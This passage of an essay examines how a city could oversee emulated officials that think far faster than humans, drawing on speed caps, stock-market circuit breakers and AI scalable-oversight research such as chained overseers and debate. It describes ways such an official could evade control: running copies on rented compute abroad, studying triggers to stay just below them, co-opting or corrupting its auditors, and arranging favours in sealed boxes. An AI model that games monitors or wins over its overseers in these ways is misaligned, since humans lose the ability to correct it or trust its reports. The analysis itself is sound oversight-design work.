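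Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing any. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department responded in November 2026 by restricting shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries in the region. An official under a speed cap could likewise rent a data centre abroad, where the city's meters and licences would not apply, and run a fast copy of itself there as an adviser.

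### States that set no cap

Some states might refuse to set a cap. According to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, the strongest argument against export controls is that they give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its own chips. Speed limits could have the same effect. If every chip from one country contained a speed limiter, governments that wanted fast officials would have a reason to buy elsewhere, and that country would lose both sales and influence over chip design.

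Two rival states could still gain from agreeing to cap their officials at *s* = 1. Sandberg observes that nothing changes if everything speeds up equally, and this holds for their negotiators, since neither side out-thinks the other if both run at *s* = 100 or both at *s* = 1. But at *s* = 100, each government's courts and voters fall behind its officials. A mutual cap would avoid this without putting either state at a disadvantage.

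Two states that agreed to a speed cap would each do best by cheating while the other complied. The sealed-chip proposal partly addresses this problem, since states could use it to prove to one another that they were keeping their commitments, but they would still need to trust that no machines existed outside the scheme. Hanson thinks global rules on copying emulations would need strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage, and the same is probably true of speed limits. Until a state could verify a rival's speed, it might allow faster officials for foreign negotiations only, but it would have to keep them away from domestic decisions.

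### Subjective time gained before detection

Even if the next check always catches a violation, an official could exceed the cap until then. At *s* = 100, it could gain up to about four subjective days between hourly signed reports, 100 days between daily ones, more than eight years between monthly electricity bills and a century between annual inspections. At *s* = 5, it could gain only five subjective months between monthly bills, no more than a human candidate might spend preparing for office.

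Checks that sometimes miss a violation take longer. If inspectors come every *D* days and each visit has a chance *q* of catching the violation, the average time to detection is:

average time = *D* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

The half appears because a violation starts, on average, halfway between two visits. If visits are monthly and each catches half of ongoing violations, a violation lasts an average of 45 days before it is caught, or about 12 subjective years at *s* = 100. Weekly visits that each catch only a fifth would shorten the average to 31.5 days.

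The response adds to the delay. The Senate's whistleblower bill gives the government up to 60 days to open an investigation after a credible report, which is 16 subjective years for an official running at *s* = 100. A city could let an auditor slow the official to *s* = 1 as soon as a report arrived. If the report were false, this would harm the city less than a complete halt, because the official could keep working at human speed. If the report proved correct, the city could restore the copy it saved at the last clean inspection, but that would not remove plans the official had written down or sent to a colleague.

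### Who controls the clock

Whoever can slow an official down has power over the government. Suppose the chair of the council controls the official's speed and opposes its budget. The chair could set the speed factor to 0.1 for the ten days before the vote, which would leave the official one subjective day to prepare. The official might notice the dates passing too quickly, but it could only complain, and writing the complaint would also take ten times as long.

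Foreign control of chips raises the same concern between countries. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and possible "backdoors", hidden ways into a chip, according to Vietnam Star. A government whose emulated ministers ran on chips with foreign-controlled licences would have more reason to worry, because the licensing office could stop its cabinet from meeting by letting a licence expire.

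A city could divide control of the official's speed among several keyholders. The off-switch proposal would allow chips to require approval from several independent bodies, and the sealed-chip proposal would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set the rules. Suppose any three of five keyholders can change the speed, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. Divided control also works better in an emergency. If each keyholder has an independent 20% chance of being unreachable at night, the city would be unable to reach the three it needs about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single keyholder.

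Those calculations don't hold if one party appoints all five keyholders. The city could give keys to bodies with different loyalties, such as the council, a court, the auditor and the opposition, and publish every speed change as it happened. Residents could then see if the official had run at a tenth of its usual speed in the week before a vote.

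## Trading halts in fast markets as a precedent

A city could let an official run fast and stop it only when something seemed to be going wrong, rather than capping its speed all the time. Stock exchanges already do this to computers that trade far faster than people can follow. Their circuit breakers halt trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit. Exchanges have used them since the late 1980s, so researchers can examine how well they work.

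### Fast trading and the crash of 6 May 2010

High-frequency trading is buying and selling by computers that act within thousandths or millionths of a second. *High Frequency Trading* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) cites estimates that it made up about 55% of trading in American shares, although neither of the two US market regulators had defined it. The programs typically make a tiny profit on each of many trades, for example by being first to detect that a price has changed on another exchange. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, and a program that responds in a millisecond could act 250 times in that interval. Such programs are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the speed of an emulated official, though not for its judgement.

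The best-documented failure of such a market lasted less than half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The failure began with the E-mini, a contract traded in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

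| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| From about 2:45 | Buyers disappear from many individual shares and funds, some of which trade for a cent |
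| 2:51 | The selling program stops |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The company had told its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The company's sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours.

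Mother Jones (2010) quotes the staffs' account of the pause. By 2:45, investors reducing their holdings had sold over 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs had bought only about 50,000. The pause relieved some of the pressure to sell, and more buyers came forward. IFM (2011), a publication of the Institute for Financial Markets, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause, but the exchange did not carry out any orders.

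One crash is not enough to show that the pause caused the recovery, because the E-mini was at its lowest price of the day and buyers might have returned anyway. The pause also covered only the E-mini. Individual shares trade on many exchanges, which had no common rule for halting trading in them, and their worst prices came after the E-mini had begun to recover.

According to the SEC, the exchanges later agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40, which affected 286 securities. The Associated Press put the total at nearly 21,000 trades. Someone who had sold shares at half their earlier price got no relief. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, cancelled no trades (CME Group, 2010).

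Explaining the crash took much longer than stopping it, and the exchange's software did not need an explanation to halt trading. The staffs published preliminary findings after 12 days, according to CFTC (2010), and their final report after 147. An official at *s* = 100 would experience more than three years before the preliminary findings and more than 40 before the final report. The final explanation was still incomplete. The staffs attributed the crash to the large sale, but in April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, though economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

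### The rules that followed

American exchanges adopted a rule for halting the whole market after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 the first halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading. During the flash crash that May, the Dow fell about 9% at its lowest point, so the rule did not stop trading.

Within two weeks the exchanges proposed a narrower rule, a five-minute pause in trading of any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10% (Schapiro 2010, testimony by the SEC's chair). The pauses began in June 2010, and price bands gradually replaced them from April 2013. For large companies, the band usually extends 5% above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges may not carry out a trade outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for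 five minutes.

The exchanges also lowered the limits for the whole market and based them on the S&P 500:

| Fall since the previous day's close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day |

The 7% limit halted the market four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The previous market-wide halt was on 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

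| Date | Time of halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Share prices had good reason to fall, and a halt is meant to give people time to think, not to hold prices up, so the lower closes don't mean the halts failed. They do show that a 15-minute pause will not reverse a fall that most traders believe is justified.

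In April 2025, when new American tariffs drove share prices down around the world, Japan briefly suspended trading in share-index futures and South Korea stopped computerised selling for five minutes. The American index never fell 7% in one day, so the market-wide halt there did not take effect.

### Rushing to act before a halt

A trader who expects a trading halt may sell at once for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough traders do this, they push the price to the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it in 1994.

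A new trading rule in China appears to have caused a magnet effect in January 2016, with investors selling early because they expected a halt. The rule halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous close, and ended trading for the day if it moved 7%. The index hit both limits on the afternoon of Monday 4 January, the day the rule took effect. On Thursday it hit both within half an hour of opening, after about 14 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days, and cited the magnet effect.

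The two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had little time before the second. The first limit was also low for a market that had fallen more than 5% on several days in 2015. But Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons that week, including a weaker currency, so no one can tell from those four days how much of the fall the rule caused.

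An official could respond to a limit in the same way. Suppose a city halts its official whenever it commits more than $5 million in seven days. The official has committed $4.5 million and is considering a $3 million contract for drains. If it waits, a smaller contract might use up the allowance first, and the council might keep it halted for weeks. It therefore has a reason to sign the drains contract tonight, even if another day of checking would be useful. At *s* = 100, it could have planned the order of its signatures several subjective months earlier.

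Under the American price bands, an exchange refuses a trade outside the band instead of accepting it and then halting. A city could prevent that last jump in the same way, by refusing any contract that would take the total over the limit. It could also make halts short and let pending decisions keep their place in the queue, so that an official would lose little by waiting.

### What happens after a pause

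Studies disagree about whether pausing trading in a single share calms the market. Pauses happen when prices are already moving wildly, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without one.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, collected all 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014. They kept the 195 that had enough trading before and after to measure. For comparison, they found 1,755 occasions between January 2009 and May 2010 when the same shares moved more than 5% in five minutes and no rule existed to pause trading in them.

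After a pause, prices were about twice as volatile as they would have been without one, and stayed that way for around 30 minutes. Volatility was also higher in the half hour before the pause, as the magnet effect predicts. The gap between buying and selling prices widened too, which made trading more expensive. But orders that traders placed during the pauses helped establish a new price, and some traders were more willing to bet against a sharp movement because they knew a pause would protect them if it continued. In the published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) still conclude that pauses cause extra volatility and do not cool markets off.

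*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) reached a more favourable result in Tokyo. It covered the 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to 2021, about 873,000 combinations of share and day. Trading paused at the morning opening in about 9% of them. The exchange sets its limits in yen, so the same percentage movement can pause one share and not another. If the limit were 15 yen for shares just under 1,000 yen and 30 yen for those just over, the first group would pause after a 1.5% move and the second after a 3% move. That difference has little to do with the companies, so it is useful for comparing shares that paused with shares that did not.

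By this method, a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31% and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Kasahara and Yamada traced the improvement to people who placed orders against the price movement during the pause. By the time trading resumed, prices had reversed about 14% of the original move. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling, which is when regulators most want pauses to work.

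The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Hautsch and Horvath compared the same market before and after the rule took effect. Their result includes the effect of traders expecting a pause, but other changes between 2009 and 2014 might also have affected it. Kasahara and Yamada compared shares that were all under the rule. This avoided the problem of changes over time, but they could not detect a magnet effect that the rule had on every share.

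Most trading pauses in Tokyo came at the opening, and a pause could end as soon as new orders brought the price back within the limit. The median pause there lasted three minutes, while an American pause lasted five minutes however quickly buyers returned. A city might copy Tokyo by letting an auditor end a halt as soon as she had a satisfactory answer.

In both markets, pauses work partly by giving people time to place orders against a price movement and profit from it. People have a less reliable incentive to challenge an official's mistakes. A losing bidder might spend the halt preparing a complaint, because winning the contract would cover the expense. Nobody profits much from finding that the official has misread the flood rules, so the city would have to pay someone to check.

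### Order delays and batch auctions

Halts leave the market's normal speed alone. Two other ideas reduce the advantage of being fast.

IEX, which was approved as a public stock exchange in the United States in 2016, delays orders by 350 millionths of a second, partly by sending them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. Suppose an investor has asked IEX to buy a share at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on all exchanges. The price falls elsewhere, and a fast trader tries to sell to the investor at the old midpoint. While the trader's order is in the coil, IEX receives the new price and lowers the investor's bid.

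IEX's delay of 350 millionths of a second works because the exchange does not apply it to its own price updates. If it did, the fast trader would still arrive first. Likewise, a city that delayed an official's payments by a day would need the auditor's stop order to reach the bank immediately. The delay would also have to be long enough for the overseer to act. IEX's delay is long enough to protect an investor whose computer adjusts prices, but too short for a person to read a contract.

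The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in 2015. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is a millionth of a second ahead can take the whole profit from a piece of news. Firms therefore spend heavily on tiny gains in speed. One spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

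Budish and colleagues studied the E-mini and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When the E-mini rises first, a trader can profit by buying the fund before its price catches up. Between 2005 and 2011 the typical length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit available from each stayed about the same. Competition among traders had raised the speed needed to earn that profit.

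Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then carries them out together at a single price. Arriving early in the interval earns nothing, so traders have to compete by offering better prices. If one trader is faster than another by a time *δ* and the interval lasts *τ*, speed matters only when news arrives in the last *δ* of the interval:

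share of the time when speed matters = *δ* / *τ*

A lead of a tenth of a millisecond is one thousandth of a 100-millisecond interval between auctions. A large exchange can operate with auctions at intervals, as Taiwan's stock exchange did during the day until it changed to continuous trading in March 2020.

Batches would help wherever governments reward whoever acts first. If a state gave out road money in the order that applications arrived, a town with an official at *s* = 100 could file a complete application within an hour of the announcement, while its neighbours were still arranging a meeting. If the state instead collected applications for 30 days and judged them together, the town would gain nothing by filing first.

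The fast official would still have had more than eight subjective years to improve its application. Batch auctions remove the reward for arriving first, but not the reward for thinking longer. The two rewards are nearly the same in a market, where the news is simple and the best response is obvious, but they differ in an application for road money. The town might deserve to win if its official had used the time to design a safer road.

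### Sandberg's test of a trigger

Sandberg treats circuit breakers as an example of governance that runs at machine speed, but only for a narrow problem. He says they need a high-quality trigger that is both necessary and sufficient, meaning that it catches every instance of trouble and causes no false alarms.

The American rule of 2010 failed the first part, because the market broke down without falling 10%. The Chinese rule probably failed the second, since a 5% move was too common there to be a reliable sign of panic. The selling program in 2010 relied on a poor-quality measure. It treated high trading volume as a sign that plenty of buyers were available, but much of the volume came from computers passing the same contracts around. Sandberg adds that even well-chosen measures, such as volume and value, could miss a change in how prices move together, which can be an early sign of trouble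 across the whole system.

When trouble is rare, false alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose an official has a seriously bad day once in 500, and a trigger fires on 80% of bad days and 1% of good ones. In 5,000 days, the trigger catches eight of the ten bad days but also fires on about 50 good ones, which is roughly six false alarms for each real one. A councillor who had ended fifty halts without finding anything wrong might not look hard at the next.

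Sandberg also warns that circuit breakers can make people feel safer than they are, because the breakers respond only to events that someone described in advance. A council with an automatic halt might decide that it needed fewer auditors, and would then be less likely to notice anything the trigger did not measure. This problem would be worse with an emulated official than it is in a market. Traders mostly want to make money and set off halts by accident, but an official that wanted to avoid a halt could spend subjective years studying the trigger and staying just below it.

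### From an exchange to a public office

Halts are easier to apply to a market than to an official. A share has a public price that a computer can compare with a limit many times a second, so nobody has to decide whether a 7% fall is fair. A city has no single number that falls when its official governs badly, so it would have to settle for a countable measure that only partly reflects the harm.

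Exchanges can also stop everyone at once, because trades take effect only when an exchange carries them out. The five-second pause stopped the fund company, the high-frequency traders and everyone else trading the E-mini, and nobody had to find their computers. When shares trade on several exchanges, a halt works only if all of them observe it, which American rules have required since 2010.

An official's decisions take effect through a bank, a land registry, a computer that issues permits and many other channels. The city could pass a law requiring every order to go through a central register before anyone acted on it. Closing the register would block orders from the official and all its copies, however fast they ran and wherever they were. It would not stop the official from making a private promise to a developer or sending a confidential file straight to a newspaper.

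An exchange can cancel trades because it knows both parties and can change its records the same evening. But cancelling them can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought a share for a dollar during the 2010 crash and sold it for $30. If the exchange cancelled only the first trade, the trader would still have to deliver a share he no longer owned. A city that cancelled a permit could similarly harm a homeowner who had already paid a builder. After the crash, the exchanges set clearer limits in advance on which trades they would cancel. A city could likewise announce that, if a halt occurred, it might cancel any permit within three days of issuing it, so homeowners would know to wait until the fourth day to hire a builder.

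Traders also know when a halt will end. The usual halts are long enough for people who watch prices all day, but far too short for a council. The table shows how much time an official at *s* = 100 would have in a halt of each length.

| Halt | Calendar time | Subjective time at *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini pause in 2010 | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Pause in a single American share | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
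| Market-wide halt at 7% or 13% | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| Halt until a council can hold an emergency meeting | 2 days | 200 days |

If the halt ended automatically after two days, a council that failed to meet would in effect approve whatever the official did next. If the halt lasted until the council voted, the official's opponents could prolong it by staying away. Exchanges can only stop or restart trading, but a city can also slow the official down. The official could return after two days at *s* = 1 and regain its speed when the council agreed, so neither side would gain much from delay.

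Trading pauses also suggest what the official should do during a pause. Traders can still enter and cancel orders while an exchange is paused, and in Tokyo this is how prices improved. An official could similarly keep drafting, answer the council's questions and withdraw decisions it regretted, while the register blocked anything new from taking effect.

### Possible triggers for an official

The table gives three things a city could count, with invented limits.

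| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss | A likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 460 decisions in a day | The same mistake repeated in hundreds of cases | One disastrous decision | Repair applications after a storm |
| More than $5 million committed in seven days | A rush of contracts | Harm that costs the city nothing, such as unfair refusals | Buying land for a school |
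| More than three irreversible acts in a week, from a published list | A series of demolitions | An irreversible act that nobody thought to list | Clearing a row of condemned houses |

The first limit assumes an office that makes an average of 400 decisions a day. If applications arrived at random, the daily total would usually stay within about 20 of the average, and would exceed 460 by chance roughly once in two years. Real applications come in bunches, so false alarms would be more frequent. An official that chose when to issue its decisions could also make 460 every day without a halt, which is 60 extra decisions a day, or about 22,000 a year.

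Robodebt shows how a halt triggered by a count of decisions might work. The Australian scheme went from fewer than 400 reviews a week to an average of about 4,600, so a limit of 1,000 a week would have stopped it almost immediately. But the increase was government policy. Ministers wanted the savings and would probably have ended the halt the same day, since the number of reviews would not have shown them that the method of calculating debts was unlawful. A halt would have helped only if someone else, such as a judge, had the power to end it and had asked to see how the computer calculated a debt.

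A spending limit is harder to evade if the city adds up every commitment, including future payments. Otherwise the official could sign a 30-year lease and count only the first month's rent. Even a complete total would not include gains or losses to other people. If the official rezoned farmland for housing, the owners might gain millions of dollars while the city's accounts stayed the same.

Irreversible acts come closest to what the council most needs to prevent, but someone has to decide which acts count as irreversible. Demolition clearly does, but a change of school boundaries is harder to classify. The city could require the official to classify each decision and have an auditor check a random sample, but the official would know that decisions it called reversible would get less attention. For demolitions and other acts that are both rare and serious, a trigger may be unnecessary, because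 the mayor could approve each one.

Each limit could also stop the official when the city most needed it to act. On the night a dam failed, the official might issue 500 evacuation orders, commit $6 million to buses and shelters, and order the demolition of four bridges that were blocking the river. It would exceed all three limits within minutes. Raising the limits during an emergency would solve this, if someone other than the official declared the emergency.

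All the triggers respond to sudden changes, so they would miss an official that was unfair from its first day or changed gradually. A circuit breaker compares today's price with yesterday's, and a share that lost 1% every trading day for four months would fall by more than half without causing a halt. If an official refused 10% of applications from one neighbourhood at first and slightly more each week, it would still make 400 decisions a day, so a trigger based on that number would not fire.

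## Overseers who also run fast

An auditor who read every file could notice gradual unfairness that an automatic trigger would miss. At ten minutes a page, it would take 17 human auditors to check everything produced by an official running at 100 times human speed. One emulated auditor running as fast as the official could do it in a sixth of its working day. A city could therefore let the official run fast and use emulations as some of its overseers, with humans above them. Nobody has built such an overseer, so the evidence comes from proposals, arithmetic and studies in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

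### What fast overseers would do

In the earlier example, an official at *s* = 100 issues a decision every 72 minutes. An emulated auditor at the same speed could study a decision for a subjective day and suspend it within 15 minutes, before the official made any further decisions that relied on it.

A fast judge would speed up appeals less, because the two sides would still need months to file their arguments. The judge could help more at the start, by reading the official's refusal on the day the homeowner appealed and, if the new interpretation of the flood rules looked unlawful, ordering the official to stop using it. A human judge could still hear her case and give the final ruling.

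A fast inspector would check the official's computers and private records. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested machine inspectors for treaties between states, according to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). A state could give such an inspector unlimited access to its secrets if the inspector could report only violations.

All three would have to report to humans who read slowly. A daily report from an auditor at *s* = 100 would cover 100 subjective days, and nobody would read hourly reports that arrived at night. The city could have the auditor suspend a suspicious decision at once and call whoever was on duty, and write ten pages a week about everything else. That is one page for every 560 the official writes, so the auditor would have great influence over what humans knew.

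Hearing from a second adviser reduces this influence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which a judge questions advisers who know more than the judge does. Judges were more accurate with two advisers who argued for opposite answers than with one, who was told to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the single adviser was human, many of the judges' mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. An honest auditor would be wrong much less than half the time, so the experiments are a better guide to cases where humans cannot assume the auditor is honest. A city could have one auditor argue against the official's decisions and another defend them before a human board.

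The paper proposes a different safeguard for people who hear from only one adviser. They accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each of which a false claim has a limited chance of passing. If that chance were one in two and the checks were independent, a false report would pass ten checks less than one time in a thousand. It is hard to find checks that a human can do quickly and that a fast auditor cannot prepare for.

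### A chain of overseers

Humans could also put overseers at intermediate speeds, so that no one has to supervise a mind very much faster than their own. If each level runs *r* times as fast as the one above it, the number of levels below the humans, including the official, is:

levels = log *s* / log *r*

At *s* = 1,000 and *r* = 10, one overseer runs at 10 times human speed, another at 100 times and the official at 1,000 times. The table assumes that the official writes one page per working hour, that checking a page takes ten minutes and that overseers write one page of report for every twenty pages they check.

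| Level | Speed factor | Pages to check each day | Overseers needed | Pages written each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1,000 | None | None | 8,000 |
| Fast overseer | 100 | 8,000 | 1.7 | 400 |
| Intermediate overseer | 10 | 400 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Human | 1 | 20 | 0.4 | None |

One human and three emulations could do work that would otherwise take 167 human auditors. But the human reads only one page for every 400 that the official writes, and a mistake can reach her uncorrected. If the fast overseer accepts a wrong reading of the flood rules, it will report that the refusals were lawful, and the overseers above it will repeat this unless they open some of the original files.

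The intermediate overseer also makes conversation easier. If it meets the council every Monday, it experiences 70 days between meetings, compared with 19 years for the official. Hanson expects emulations to cluster at a few common speeds, each about eight times the next, partly because similar speeds help emulations that talk to each other frequently. That ratio is close to the 10 in the table, though he was describing an economy, not a system of oversight.

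### Armstrong's "Chaining God"

Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2008) proposed a similar chain for AI systems too intelligent for humans to understand. Humans would examine the first AI, which is simple enough for them to trust. That AI would check a more advanced one, and so on up to the most capable. Armstrong said in a seminar abstract that this would replace the hard problem of making an AI friendly to people with the somewhat easier problem of trust.

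*AGI Chaining*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists what to do if a link in the chain fails. If any AI called itself or another untrustworthy, the chain would collect information about the fault and humans would start again from scratch. Humans would also start again if the AIs passed every check but behaved badly. If the chain could prevent humans from shutting it down, humans could only negotiate. If the chain broke without anyone noticing, the post says, humanity would probably be doomed. The post also acknowledges that the method would be slow, because each AI would have to be simple enough for the one before it to understand.

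A chain of emulations should be easier to check than a chain of increasingly intelligent AIs, because its members would differ mainly in speed. An overseer at *s* = 10 could understand an official at *s* = 100 if the official waited for it, whereas a less intelligent AI might never understand a more intelligent one. But starting again would be harder in a city than in a laboratory. The city could restore an earlier copy of every emulation in the chain, but the permits and contracts they had approved would still exist.

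### The chance that every link is sound

If each of *n* links is sound with probability *p*, and they fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them are sound is:

*p*^*n*

If a chain of oversight has three links that are each 90% reliable, the whole chain is about 73% reliable. A broken link does harm only if the official also misbehaves. If there were a 10% chance of the official misbehaving, the chance of undetected misconduct would be about 2.7%, compared with 10% for an official with no overseers. The real figure would probably be higher, because a dishonest official has a reason to mislead or corrupt its overseers.

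Adding links narrows each speed gap, which may make each link more reliable. Suppose an official runs at *s* = 1,000, and each link has a 2% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to speed, plus 1% times the speed ratio *r*.

| Links | Speed ratio (*r*) | Chance that each link fails | Chance that all links are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 34% | 44% |
| 3 | 10 | 12% | 68% |
| 5 | 4 | 6% | 73% |
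| 10 | 2 | 4% | 66% |

With these invented figures, five links are best. Beyond that, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this problem for AI systems, using chains in which trusted models oversee a stronger one, which then becomes a trusted overseer itself. The paper calculates how many levels give the best chance of success and applies the theory to four games between an overseer and a stronger AI. It measures ability with Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. When the stronger AI was 400 points ahead in general ability, the chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about exposing liars, 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. The chances were lower for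 stronger systems.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for emulations because they describe differences in ability, which, unlike differences in speed, an overseer cannot overcome by asking the official to wait. They do show that success can depend heavily on the task. Hearing two sides of an argument may be much easier than finding something an official has hidden.

A second overseer at each link would help if the two failed independently. If each had a 90% chance of noticing a problem and either could raise the alarm, the link would be 99% reliable and a chain of three would be 97% reliable. Two copies of the same person would add much less, because they would have the same blind spots and probably the same loyalties.

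Copies may also protect one another. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though they might also solve problems of global coordination. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a "clan" and expects emulations to trust their clans more than humans trust their families. He thinks favouritism within clans would be a more serious problem than family favouritism is among humans, and that suppressing it would take strong policies. A city could require an official's auditor to come from a different clan, but the two clans might still have business together elsewhere.

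Emulation also makes it possible to test overseers. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, and to behave especially well in unusual situations because they suspect a test. A city could offer an auditor a simulated bribe. If nine out of ten bribe offers were tests, an auditor that accepted one would probably be in a test. The tests would have to be convincing, because a fast auditor would have plenty of time to look for differences between them and its real work.

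### Short-lived inspectors

An official may have good reasons to keep some records private, such as residents' medical details or the most it would pay for land. Hanson suggests using spurs, the short-lived copies that emulations make for single tasks. A police spur could read all of the official's private files, report only the legal violations it found, and then end. At *s* = 100, eight hours of reading would take less than five minutes.

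The spur needs a computer that sends out nothing except the report, and someone other than the official has to run it. The law has to define violations in advance, because a spur that could report anything "improper" could reveal almost anything. Even a form with 20 boxes, each ticked or empty, can distinguish about a million messages, enough to leak the price the official would pay. The city could limit the leak by using fewer boxes, or by having an independent inspector repeat the search before anyone acted on the report.

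Ending a spur after it reports protects privacy, which makes spurs acceptable, but it also makes them hard to question. If a spur falsely reported a bribe, the official could not ask it what it had seen. A court could open the file that the spur named, but this would reduce privacy. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember a task, but humans who thought spurs were conscious might see it as killing them.

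### Sealed consultations

Sometimes the official needs to persuade an overseer without revealing its secret. In *Bits Of Secrets*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines copying both minds into an isolated "box", where one explains its reasons to the other. The box returns only a yes or no, chosen by the listener's copy, and the operator then erases everything inside. In his example, someone wants an associate to avoid a party because an ex will be there, but does not want to reveal that the ex is in town.

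A city could use a box for a secret land purchase. The official's copy would show the auditor's copy the plans and the price, and the auditor outside would learn only whether its copy approved. The box would need several precautions:

- It should run for a standard length of time, because a longer conversation would suggest a difficult case.
- It should offer the same wide range of information sources each time and hide which ones the copies use.
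- An independent judge should be inside, with the power to return "void", because the official's copy could threaten the auditor to get a "yes".

Asking for a box still reveals that an official has something to hide. Repeated requests reveal more, because 20 yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as the inspector's 20 boxes. Hanson also suggests reducing the cost by letting people bet on what a box would return and running only a small share of the boxes.

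A biological mayor cannot use a box directly, because nobody can copy her and erase the copy. She would have to send an emulated auditor and trust an answer without reasons, which the auditor outside could not explain either. Hanson points out that boxes would make self-deception easier, since someone could act on information without keeping it in their mind. An official could have its copies arrange a favour in a box, then truthfully say that it remembered no such arrangement. A city would therefore have to forbid private boxes or keep a public list of when each one ran and who was inside.

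These devices also help rulers. Hanson thinks a ruler could put copies of itself in positions of trust and use boxes to reassure wary citizens.

### Trusting two fast parties

The main argument for fast overseers is that only they can read everything in time. Human auditors can sample decisions or read summaries, but neither is enough to stop a particular bad decision before the official builds on it. Sandberg notes that real organisations tend to have faster subsystems at lower levels for similar reasons, and that empires gave local governors power so that someone could respond before orders arrived from the capital. Fast overseers would also let a city keep the benefits of a fast official, such as a full answer to every objector the next morning.

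But this requires humans to trust two fast parties instead of one, and humans could not follow the dealings between them. At *s* = 100, the official and its auditor could work together for 400 subjective years in a four-year term, building up jokes, habits and a history of compromises that no human had seen. Sandberg says that leaving control to automation creates a "delegation problem", and a fast auditor moves that problem from the official to the auditor.

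The pace of conversation would bring the auditor and the official closer together. Sandberg observes that organisations tend to sideline people who respond slowly, because the slowest participant sets the speed of an exchange. If the auditor had a doubt about a permit, the official could explain it within minutes of subjective time, while a human supervisor who replied the next morning would keep the auditor waiting for two subjective months. Even an honest auditor would have good reason to ask the official first, and after enough of these conversations it might come to share the official's view of the city.

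A city could replace the auditor often. At *s* = 100, a new auditor every 18 days would limit each one to five subjective years with the official. The city could also start a fresh copy of the same auditor each time, saved before it met the official. That copy would have no friendship to protect, but the official would remember all its predecessors and know which arguments had worked on them. Choosing emulations of different people by lottery would make it harder for the official to reuse those arguments.

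The auditor could also run faster than the official. Hanson expects the slower of two emulations to be easier to read, so an official at *s* = 10 would struggle to hide much from an auditor at *s* = 100. The city would lose some of the official's speed, and humans would find the auditor harder to supervise than the official, so the auditor should only be able to suspend and report decisions.

### Powers that humans could keep

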